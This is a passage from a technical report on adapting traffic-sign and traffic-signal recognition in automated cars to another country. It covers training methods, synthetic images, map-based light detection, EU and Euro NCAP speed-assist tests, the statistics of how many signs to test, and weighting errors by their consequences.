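4. They then mix the result with the original weights: new weights = β × original weights + (1 − β) × trained weights.
5. The next epoch starts from the mixed weights. There are ten epochs in all.

If a weight was 0.50 in the original CLIP and the first epoch raises it to 0.90, mixing with β = 0.3 gives 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.78, and the second epoch starts from there. The effect builds up over successive epochs. If every epoch moved a weight by the same distance d and β stayed at 0.2, the weight would be about 3.6d from its original value after ten epochs, instead of 10d.

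In TSCLIP, β changes from epoch to epoch:

β = (1 + cos(πt / 2T)) / (2γ) × (L_train + L_original) / L_original

Here t is the current epoch, T is the total number of epochs and γ is a constant that scales β. L_train is the current training loss, a measure of the network's errors, and L_original is the loss of the original CLIP on validation images. With γ = 5 and a training loss half that of the original model, β is about 0.30 after the first epoch. After epoch 10, with the training loss down to a tenth of the original model's, β is 0.11. The original weights therefore count for more early in training and when the training loss is high.

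The researchers tried four values of γ, and 5 worked best. Accuracy fell with γ = 1. Based on the formula, this may be because β then starts above 1. That makes (1 − β) negative, so the mixing pushes the weights in the opposite direction from what the network has just learned.

To find out which parts of the method help, the researchers started from an older method, Wise-FT, which mixes the weights only once, after training. They added their own changes step by step. They trained each version on Chinese and Slovenian signs, and the table gives its average accuracy on the other test sets.

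| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Wise-FT | 0.7375 |
| With scene descriptions | 0.7410 |
| With rules | 0.7412 |
| With both kinds of text | 0.7455 |
| And mixing after every epoch | 0.7567 |
| And an adjustable β (full TSCLIP) | 0.7683 |

The texts account for 0.8 points of the 3.1-point gain and the mixing for 2.3. But the paper's main comparison, which has the same settings, shows a gain of only 2.5 points, from 0.7442 for Wise-FT to 0.7695 for TSCLIP. The two Wise-FT figures differ by 0.7 points without explanation, about as much as the texts contribute. So there is fairly good evidence that the mixing helps, but the benefit of writing out each sign's rule could be noise.

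TSCLIP doesn't help with signs that look the same but mean different things in different countries, since a British 50 would match the example text above just as well as a French one. The method also needs labelled photographs of signs, though they don't have to come from the country where the car will drive.

### Making training images from drawings

Governments publish drawings of their signs, so a manufacturer can have an example of every class before photographing any roads. The simplest way to use the drawings is template matching, in which software reduces the cropped camera image of a sign and each drawing to a list of visual features, then picks the closest drawing. In the comparison by Gan and colleagues, two such methods recognised only 11% to 67% of signs, depending on the dataset. Real signs can be faded, tilted, shaded or partly hidden, which can alter their appearance more than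 the small differences that separate similar drawings.

Tabelini and colleagues used the drawings to make artificial training images instead. Their software pastes one or more signs into an ordinary photograph, after tilting and resizing each drawing and matching its brightness to its surroundings. It then adds noise, softens the edges and blurs the picture. Because the software places the signs, their positions are already known and nobody has to draw boxes around them. It can also show rare signs as often as common ones.

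They made 70,000 such images for each country and tested the detectors on real street photographs. The scores are mean average precision, in percent.

| Test country | Trained on real photographs | Trained on pasted drawings | Pasted drawings first, then real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 85.5 | 80.3 | 89.9 |
| China | 89.3 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Germany | 79.5 | 91.8 | 98.5 |

Detectors trained on drawings, with no real photographs of local signs, came within about 6 points of those trained on the large Belgian and Chinese datasets. They beat the one trained on German photographs by 12 points, mainly because the German dataset is less than a tenth the size of the other two. Matching the detectors trained on drawings took about 2,000 real photographs in Belgium and 1,250 in China. Training on both photographs and drawings worked better than training on either alone in all three countries.

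Crude pictures were good enough as long as their brightness was matched. Without the brightness matching, the German score fell from 92% to 23%, and without the tilting and resizing it fell to 46%. A more sophisticated way of blending the signs into the background also lowered the score, to 86%. Street scenes made worse backgrounds than other photographs, probably because some contained real signs that the software treated as background. But detectors trained without street scenes sometimes mistook headlights and traffic lights for signs.

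Two choices in the tests make the method look somewhat safer than it is. All the test photographs contained at least one sign, so the tests didn't measure how often the detectors report signs on roads without any. The Chinese test covered only classes with at least 100 examples, which leaves out the rare signs that drawings should help with most.

More realistic images narrow the gap to real photographs further. Sielemann and colleagues trained a network on more than 200 worn signs, then used it to add dirt and damage to clean drawings. A classifier trained on the resulting images recognised 98.3% of real German signs, compared with 76.4% for one trained on images from a simpler simulator. Training on real photographs gave 99.9%, or one error per thousand signs instead of 17. The wear model was trained only on signs from Karlsruhe and can't handle grey areas on a sign, so it would need checking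 before use on another country's catalogue.

A detector trained on drawings also depends on the catalogue being complete, including old designs that are still on the road.

### Letting a multimodal model look signs up

Large multimodal models can use the drawings without any training. Gan and colleagues do this with a method called cross-domain multi-step thinking (CdMT). A separate program first cuts the sign out of the street photograph. The model then receives the whole photograph with the sign's coordinates, describes the scene and lists ten possible answers. It also receives the descriptions of official drawings mentioned earlier, and notes on how similar signs differ. Finally, it compares the cropped sign with all of this and chooses an answer.

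The large gains reported earlier for GPT-4o depend on how the model is prompted. When it had to list possible answers without being given the sign's coordinates, accuracy in Sapporo fell from 80% to 75%, because it described the wrong sign in pictures that contained several. When it was also given the coordinates, accuracy rose to 89%. LLaVA-1.5, a weaker model, improved from 9% to only 35% in Sapporo, so good instructions can't make up for a model that misses details in the image.

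Experts have to choose which pairs of signs are similar enough to need a note, and a catalogue of 200 signs contains 19,900 pairs. All five test datasets were also filmed in sunny weather.

SignRAG, the database system that Zhu and colleagues tested in Ohio, also works from descriptions of official drawings. On the road, the closest entry was correct only 63% of the time, so the 82% reported earlier depends on a language model that chooses among the five closest entries. Most signs outside the catalogue were much further from their closest entry than catalogued signs were, so a simple distance limit could reject many of them, which would be useful abroad.

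To adapt SignRAG to another country, an engineer would replace its drawings of Ohio signs with drawings of that country's signs. Nobody appears to have tested this yet. SignRAG's descriptions replace numbers with phrases such as "two-digit number", so for a speed-limit sign it returns only a code for the type of sign, and another component has to read the limit.

Both methods are slow. CdMT takes 1.2 seconds per sign with GPT-4o, during which a car at 50 km/h covers 17 metres. SignRAG takes 4 seconds on average, during which the same car covers 56 metres, and its slowest answer took 32 seconds. Zhu and colleagues consider SignRAG impractical for use while driving but well suited to recorded images. It could label photographs for training a faster network, or add signs to a map.

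Direction signs and lane diagrams are harder to look up, because each one combines arrows, place names and symbols in its own way and has no standard drawing. In 2026, *SignReasoner* tested whether models could recover the structure of such signs. Without extra training, the best model got 64% right.

### Storing signs and signals in a map

A map made in advance can record the position of every traffic light and the lanes it controls. Possatti and colleagues built one for their tests in Brazil by driving each route once. Their detector found lights in the recorded images, and the lidar points inside its bounding boxes gave the lights' positions. The researchers then removed false detections and lights that didn't apply to the route.

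When the car later comes within 100 metres of a stored light, the system calculates where the light should appear in the camera image. It ignores detections outside a circle around that point whose radius represents 1.5 metres, and uses the state of the closest remaining detection. This margin allows for errors in the car's position, which were below 0.3 metres. Errors in the car's heading matter more at long range, since one degree shifts the expected point by about 1.7 metres at 100 metres.

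For near-side signals, this keeps the car from choosing the wrong light. A car waiting in Germany would look for its signal at the stop line and ignore a green light at the next junction. If its own signal is above the camera's view, the system finds nothing at the expected place and reports "off". Possatti and colleagues' car stops for "off" as it does for red, so it would no longer run the red light, but it might never move, even when the light turns green.

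The map can help a little here too, because the car can use it to plan where to stop. With the 50-degree camera from the earlier example, stopping 3 metres before the line instead of 1 metre would bring a lamp 3 metres up a roadside post back into view. To see the overhead lamp, the car would have to stop about 11 metres back, which isn't practical, so it needs a wider camera.

Possatti and colleagues' system can fail when traffic lights change after the survey. If workers have removed a light or moved it by several metres, the system reports "off" and the car stops unnecessarily. The same thing happened in one test when a truck hid a light. A new light is far more dangerous. The system runs its detector only near stored lights, so it would report that there was no traffic light, and the car could drive through on red. The researchers tested the system on the avenue they had just mapped and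 didn't try a changed road.

The obvious precaution is to run the detector everywhere and slow down for any signal that isn't on the map. This brings back some of the false alarms the map was meant to remove, and it works only if the detector can recognise the country's signals without the map. Making the map also depends on a detector that can recognise those signals, but people can correct its mistakes before any car relies on the map.

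### Changing the road

Part 5 of the American manual, which covers automated vehicles, lists changes that road agencies should consider. According to Caltrans' *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), California's edition of the chapter, these include:

- lane and edge lines at least 6 inches (15 centimetres) wide, and dashes and gaps of uniform length
- dark contrast markings beside white lines on pale surfaces
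- raised markers only in addition to painted lines, which rules out lanes marked by Botts' dots alone
- the same signal mounting along a whole route, either overhead or on posts, and the same number of signals per approach
- reflective borders around signals, and LED lamps whose flicker doesn't confuse cameras
- prompt removal of old markings at long-term roadworks.

None of this is compulsory. The chapter's one strict rule on signs is that codes only machines can read must be invisible to people. Such codes could in principle solve the border problem, because a code for "60 km/h" would work on a sign of any design. But countries would first have to agree on a code, and cars would need cameras that can detect it.

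Wider lines and uniform dashes should help any lane detector, foreign or not. The advice on signals is about consistency within one route, so it doesn't make American junctions more like German ones. It could even widen one difference between countries, because the chapter recommends flashing yellow arrows for turns where drivers must give way, and this arrow has a different meaning in France.

The chapter is likely to change. Boudreau reports in *Chair's Message* (2026) that the National Committee on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, which recommends changes to the manual, approved a review of Part 5 in June. This approval doesn't change the manual itself. The revision described in the Federal Highway Administration's *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2026) made only technical corrections. According to Boudreau, the agency is working on a more substantial revision that will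 need a public consultation. Wisconsin's transport department (WisDOT) says in its training slides that the committee and the agency are working with vehicle manufacturers to expand Part 5.

A 2019 EU road safety directive requires member states to pay attention to how well drivers and driver-assistance systems can detect and read signs and markings, and allows the European Commission to set common specifications. The European Union Road Federation, an industry group, recommends lines at least 15 centimetres wide, the same as the American figure, with a minimum brightness when lit by headlights. A separate 2023 directive is gradually requiring member states to publish some traffic rules, including speed limits, as digital data. These data may be more useful than better paint to a car crossing a border, because they can include the unit of a speed limit and don't depend on what the sign looks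 like.

A manufacturer that wants to sell cars in a new country next year can't wait for road changes like these. Finland allowed ten years just to replace its old signs, and signal posts can stand for decades. During the changeover, cars have to handle both the old and new layouts.

Supporters of such changes reply that they also help human drivers, so an agency needn't justify the cost by automated cars alone. Caltrans cautiously describes them as "potentially benefitting human drivers". The argument is convincing for lines, because crews repaint them every few years anyway and widening a line from 4 inches to 6 takes 50% more paint. It is much weaker for signals, because moving them requires new posts and cables, and drivers who grew up with the existing layout may gain little.

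## Checking on the road that the system reads the new country correctly

Whichever remedy a manufacturer chooses, someone still has to drive in the new country and count the system's mistakes. Since July 2024, every newly registered car in the European Union has needed Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA), which displays the current speed limit and warns drivers who exceed it. Drivers take these cars across borders every day, so there is already plenty of experience with ordinary cars. ISA covers only speed limits, so a good ISA result is not evidence that a car can read stop signs, lane markings or traffic lights.

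### What EU law requires

The European Commission's ISA regulation lists each member state's speed-limit signs and the limit the car should display for each. Some signs only imply a limit, so the software needs the national rule to interpret them. For a passenger car, the sign at the start of a motorway means 120 km/h in Belgium, 130 in Czechia and 140 in Bulgaria. The software may detect the country automatically or let the driver select it, and it keeps a manual selection after the car restarts. A driver who selected Belgium and forgot to change the setting could therefore see 120 on a Bulgarian motorway.

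For approval, a testing organisation picks at least three different numerical speed limit signs used in the country where it tests, including an electronic one. It places them where the car's map doesn't list them, so the car can't get the limit from the map. The car must display the right limit within two seconds of passing each sign, or 72 metres at 130 km/h. The organisation runs a similar test on at least three signs with implied limits. The manufacturer submits documents for the rest of the sign catalogue.

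There is also a road test of 400 kilometres, or as little as 300 if the score has settled by then. Towns, country roads and motorways must each make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15% of the distance must be in darkness. The score is

share correct = distance with the correct limit / total distance

To pass, the car needs 90% overall and 80% on each type of road. The whole route is allowed to be in one country. For the rest of the EU, the manufacturer documents its "due diligence", such as an analysis of difficult situations there, and the testing organisation judges whether it was adequate.

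The testers don't count stretches where a sign is partly hidden, its position is ambiguous, or extra information about vehicle types, times or weather makes it unclear whether the sign applies. They also leave out signs with implied limits that a country introduced or changed in the previous 12 months. These exclusions remove many of the national peculiarities that a border test should look for. The manufacturer can still ask to count an excluded stretch if the car got it right.

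The catalogue's answer can even differ from the real limit. For a car leaving a Belgian town, the expected answer is 90 km/h, with 70 also allowed if the system can tell which region it is in. The normal limit outside towns in Flanders is 70, but the test still counts a car that displays 90 there as correct.

Scoring by distance also gives very little weight to errors on short stretches. Suppose a car misses all 40 residential zones on a 400-kilometre route, each 250 metres long. Together they cover 10 kilometres, or 2.5% of the route. If the route includes 100 kilometres of town driving, the car is still right for 90% of that distance and passes, although it failed to recognise a whole class of sign.

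### What independent road tests found

According to Auto Express, the British safety centre Thatcham Research tested an MG ZS, a BMW i5 and a Tesla Model Y on British roads, driving a little over 4,500 miles. It scored the cars both by distance and by whether they displayed the right limit each time the limit changed. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) gives the results for the best and worst cars.

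| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by event |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Worst | 91.3% | 74.3% |

The worst car scored above the EU's overall pass mark of 90% but got about one change in four wrong. If each change begins a new stretch of road, the car made errors on 26% of the stretches but over only 9% of the distance. The average error therefore covered about a third as much road as the average stretch, either because the stretch was short or because the car soon corrected itself.

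Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, now uses both measures too. According to Euro NCAP's *On-road driving*, the test route was only about 100 kilometres long until 2025. The *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) requires a route of at least 2,000 kilometres through three to five countries, with at least 20% of the distance in each. It counts a change in either the real speed limit or the displayed one as an event, so a false alarm is an error. What Car?'s *2026 car safety update* reports that the new test should stop manufacturers from tuning their systems to one or two countries.

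The pass mark by distance is 80%, lower than the EU's, but the score covers every kind of speed limit. The score by event covers only the kinds that the manufacturer claims to support. The November 2024 draft, Euro NCAP (2024), set the pass mark by event at 80%, but the July 2026 edition gives it as "80 -10%", which may mean that 70% is enough. Thatcham's worst car would pass only if the mark is 70%.

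Ruiz de Lara (2026), in *El SUV que menos se equivoca con los límites de velocidad*, reports that the new BMW X5 got the speed limit right in 91% of cases on real roads, the best result in its round of Euro NCAP tests in November. Even the best car in that round was therefore wrong in about one case in 11.

An average over several countries can also hide a bad result in one of them. Take a route with 40% of its length in each of two countries and 20% in a third. A car that is right over 95% of the distance in the first two and only 25% in the third scores

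0.4 × 95% + 0.4 × 95% + 0.2 × 25% = 81%

and passes. Anyone using such a score to judge a border crossing needs the figure for each country. Town driving is also a small part of the test, at 5% to 10% of the distance in each country. If a country contributes 400 kilometres, that is only 20 to 40 kilometres in towns.

Both Euro NCAP and the EU road test score the complete system, including its map, so a high score doesn't show that the camera can read the country's signs. A separate EU test checks this by using signs that are missing from the map, but it may include as few as three numerical sign designs.

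### Errors that come from the country's own signs

The clearest recent example is from Germany, where a yellow sign with a town's name starts a 50 km/h limit without showing the number. Schwarzer's *Traffic sign recognition and ISA* reported shortly before the July 2024 deadline that a Tesla Model Y didn't recognise these signs. A car that relies on its camera and misses the sign could keep displaying the country-road limit, normally 100 km/h, as it enters a town. The US has no general rule that a town-name sign sets a speed limit, so a system developed there would not have needed to handle one.

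Schwarzer also describes errors that have little to do with how a country designs its signs. Some cars took symbols on truck tarpaulins for speed limits, and a BMW iX2 misread an electronic sign when the sun was low. An MG4 displayed wrong limits so often that the testers switched the system off. These errors could also happen at home, so they don't show that crossing a border caused them.

In Australia and New Zealand, sign recognition systems often failed on the wording of signs. Austroads, the association of the two countries' road agencies, tested cars on a track and on roads around Sydney, Melbourne and Auckland for its report *Implications of Traffic Sign Recognition (TSR) Systems for Road Operators* (2018). Arup, the engineering firm that developed the study, reports that the cars couldn't interpret signs such as "End Zone". At school zones, they read the speed limit but not the times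 when it applied, so they used the school limit at all hours. An ordinary classification test would count those speed readings as correct.

Electronic signs caused even more errors on motorways in Queensland. iMOVE Australia (2020) summarises a 2019 trial in which seven cars covered 5,500 kilometres. The cars misread or failed to read electronic speed signs 65% of the time on open roads and 95% of the time in a tunnel. Lane-keeping systems also switched themselves off at emergency bays, dashed lines and temporary roadworks markings.

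Electronic signs may look steady to a driver but flicker in a camera image, and their standards vary. The EU catalogue specifies a refresh rate of at least 1,000 times a second so that cameras can capture them. Austroads' *Guidance and Readability Criteria for Traffic Sign Recognition Systems Reading Electronic Signs* (2020) proposes criteria for electronic signs in Australia and New Zealand. The Australian results are too old to predict how a 2026 car would perform, but they show which signs are worth testing. CarExpert reports that ANCAP, the Australasian counterpart of Euro NCAP, will assess speed assistance on local signs under its 2026 rules.

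In Britain, all three of Thatcham's cars displayed limits that don't exist there, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Awan doesn't explain why. The low numbers could come from signs in car parks or on private land, and the 100 from a sticker on a foreign coach or trailer. Thatcham's engineers recommend filtering out limits that the country doesn't use. This would remove the 100, but it wouldn't help if a car misread 30 as 50, since both are valid British limits.

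Testers have to compare misreadings abroad with the error rate at home. In *Analysis of Market-Ready Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Cars*, researchers placed speed-limit and no-overtaking signs on a test field and drove 17 cars from 14 brands past them. The cars misread 5% of the unaltered signs. Small changes to the design could make accuracy much worse, which is a reason to test national variants that people can barely tell apart.

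There is much less public evidence about driverless cars. In 2025, the American company Waymo was preparing a service in London and testing in Tokyo, while Uber and the Chinese developer Momenta announced tests in Munich for 2026. No public count of misread signs or signals appears to exist for any of these cities. Kilometres driven without a crash can't replace such a count, because a car can misread a sign or signal without crashing if a human supervisor corrects the mistake or the road is empty.

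### How many signs are enough

The earlier figure of 59 signs for 95% recall is one case of a general rule. If a car's true error rate is p, the chance that it reads n different signs of one class without a mistake is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the system reads 300 signs with no errors, the tester can claim an error rate under 1%. Claiming a rate under 0.1% requires 3,000 signs with no errors.

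Errors raise the number of signs needed.

| Errors found | Upper bound | Signs for "under 1%" | Signs for "under 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 780 | 7,800 |

The team has to choose n, the number of signs to test, before it starts. If it keeps driving until the result looks good enough, the bound will be too favourable. If it finds an error after 200 signs and retrains the network, the results from those 200 no longer count, because they came from the earlier version.

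The formula also assumes that the encounters are independent. Passing the same sign 300 times mostly repeats one observation, since the design, the mounting and the background stay the same and only the light, the weather and the traffic change. Survey statisticians use a formula that gives a rough idea of how much such repeats are worth. For m signs that the car passes k times each,

effective number = m × k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

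where r measures how strongly the results for one sign resemble each other, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With r = 0.9, 300 passes of one sign are worth about 1.1 signs. Ten passes of each of 30 signs are worth about 33, which supports an error rate under 9%, not under 1%.

Different signs may not be independent samples either. If all 300 are in Munich, the same contractors may have installed many of them to the same local specification, so the result is evidence more about Munich than about Germany. A better sample includes signs from different regions and road types, recorded at different times of day.

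Rare signs make this impractical. If a sign appears once every 500 kilometres, a car has to drive at least 150,000 kilometres to pass 300 different ones. Euro NCAP's 2,000 kilometres would include about four, and perhaps only one in a given country. Some signs appear fewer than 300 times in the whole country.

Combining all the rare signs into one group gives a larger sample, but it can hide a complete failure on one design. Suppose a design makes up 0.5% of the group and the car misreads it every time. The chance that a random sample of 300 signs contains none of that design is 0.995^300, or about 22%. The tester would then report an error rate under 1%, which is correct for the group but doesn't show that the car always misreads that design.

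It is better to look up where the rare signs are, using road agencies' records or street-photo maps, and drive to them. If a country has only 12 examples of a dangerous sign, the team can visit all 12 by day and by night. It can also put up official sign panels on a test track, as the EU's tests do with numerical signs. This tests whether the system can read the design at different distances and in different light, but not amid the clutter around real signs. Even if the system reads all 12 signs correctly, its error rate on new signs of that class could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence, so the safety case has to rely on something besides the camera, such as a map entry checked by a person.

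Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Speed Assist Systems Test Protocol* (2025), which applies to trucks, requires at least 100 kilometres of driving on public roads. This driving is meant to check evidence that the manufacturer has already supplied, and is "not intended to provide statistically significant evidence" of performance across Europe.

### Weighting errors by consequence

A missed parking sign may cost the owner a fine, while a missed stop sign may cause a crash. Counting both as one error tells a reviewer little about safety. The US standards institute NIST, in its profile for traffic-sign recognition, describes a risk register, a table that records the likelihood and the impact of each risk. For driving perception, one can estimate the harm per 1,000 kilometres as

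harm = encounters × error rate × share not caught × cost

The third factor is the share of errors that no other part of the car corrects in time. The numbers in this example are invented, and the harm from a missed parking sign is set at 1.

| Error | Encounters | Error rate | Share not caught | Cost | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking sign missed | 200 | 10% | 100% | 1 | 20 |
| Stop sign missed | 20 | 1% | 50% | 1,000 | 100 |
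| Red light read as green | 100 | 0.1% | 10% | 10,000 | 100 |

Parking signs account for more than 98% of the errors but only 9% of the harm. Halving the parking errors would raise overall accuracy from 93.7% to 96.8% but reduce the harm only from 220 to 210. Halving the missed stop signs would reduce the harm to 170, though accuracy would barely change.

The table of errors should list which label replaced which, because the direction of an error also affects its consequences. A car that reads a limit of 50 as 80 may go too fast. If it reads 80 as 50, it annoys the drivers behind and can brake sharply if its cruise control follows the displayed limit. Reading a green light as red can cause a rear-end collision, but reading a red light as green can send the car into crossing traffic.

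The penalties assigned to different errors are a matter of judgement, and a team could choose them to make its product look good. One safeguard is to set a maximum error rate, before the test, for each class that is dangerous to misread, so that good results on low-risk signs can't make up for bad results on stop signs.

For traffic lights, even 3,000 different signals without an error are weak evidence, because they only support an error rate below about 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, a fleet of 100 cars that each meet 50 red lights a day would read five red lights as green every day. Supporting a rate under one in a million would take three million independent encounters without an error, more than any test before launch can provide. The developer therefore has to show that something else would catch most of the errors.

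### What can catch an error, and when the checks fail together

The simplest check is to read the same sign in several frames, which helps when glare, blur or a passing truck spoils some of them. If each reading had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of five readings would be wrong less than 1% of the time. The check helps much less with a foreign design, because successive frames show the same sign to the same network. If the network doesn't recognize the design, all five readings will probably be wrong in the same way, and the error rate stays near 10%.

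A map is a more independent check. The ISA regulation describes combining a camera, satellite position and a digital map as the preferred and most reliable option. Suppose the camera and the map each give the wrong limit 5% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong 0.25% of the time. If the map is also wrong in half of the cases where the camera is wrong, that rises to 2.5%.

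The camera and the map often fail on the same sign. At roadworks, the temporary sign may be unusual, and the map won't show it yet. On the Queensland motorways, cameras failed on most electronic signs, and a stored map can't supply a limit that changes with the traffic. Schwarzer reports that many cars get new map data only every year and a half. If the developer built the map with the same detector that the car uses, a sign that the detector can't recognise may also be missing from the map.

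A wrong country setting is a worse shared cause of failure, because it can simultaneously change the meaning of each label, the unit of the speed limit and the list of limits that the software considers possible. In a British car still set to Belgium, a filter for implausible limits would accept 120 and might not reject any of the readings it should.

The map also helps only if the car acts when the map and the sign disagree. Austroads' *Traffic signs need changes to support automated vehicles* predicts that most manufacturers will keep treating signs as the "ground truth" and use databases of speed zones as a supplement. The car could instead treat a disagreement as a warning and keep to the lower limit until it reads another sign.

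Lidar and radar can detect a car approaching from the side in time to brake, if no building or truck blocks the view, but they can't detect the colour of a traffic light. At an empty junction, they provide no evidence that the light is red. Traffic stopping in the next lane is a useful clue that it is, although that lane may have its own signal.

Developers can measure how well these checks work without waiting for real misreadings. In simulation or on a test track, they replace a correct label with a wrong one, for example "red" with "green", and record whether the car still stops. If it stops in all of 300 different situations, the same formula supports a claim that the checks miss fewer than 1% of such errors. Combined with a misreading rate under 0.1%, that would put the rate of uncaught errors at roughly one in 100,000. The calculation holds only if the tested situations resemble those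 in which the camera really fails. If real misreadings happen mainly in fog, when lidar also performs badly, tests in clear weather will overestimate how well the checks work.

### What a reviewer should ask to see

- The sign-by-sign comparison of the two countries, with a test result or the word "untested" beside every entry, and similar lists for lane markings and signals.
- For each dangerous class, the number of different physical devices tested, the errors and the 95% upper bound.
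- Separate results for each country, scored by event as well as by distance, with the same car's results at home.
- Every stretch or sign left out of the score, and the reason.
- Results for the camera alone and for the complete system with its map.
- A list of which labels replaced which, weighted by consequence.
- Traffic-light results from the stop line, including changes from red to green.
- Tests with a wrong country setting, an outdated map and a device the model has no label for.
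- The versions of the camera, software and map, and a rule for repeating the tests when any of them changes.
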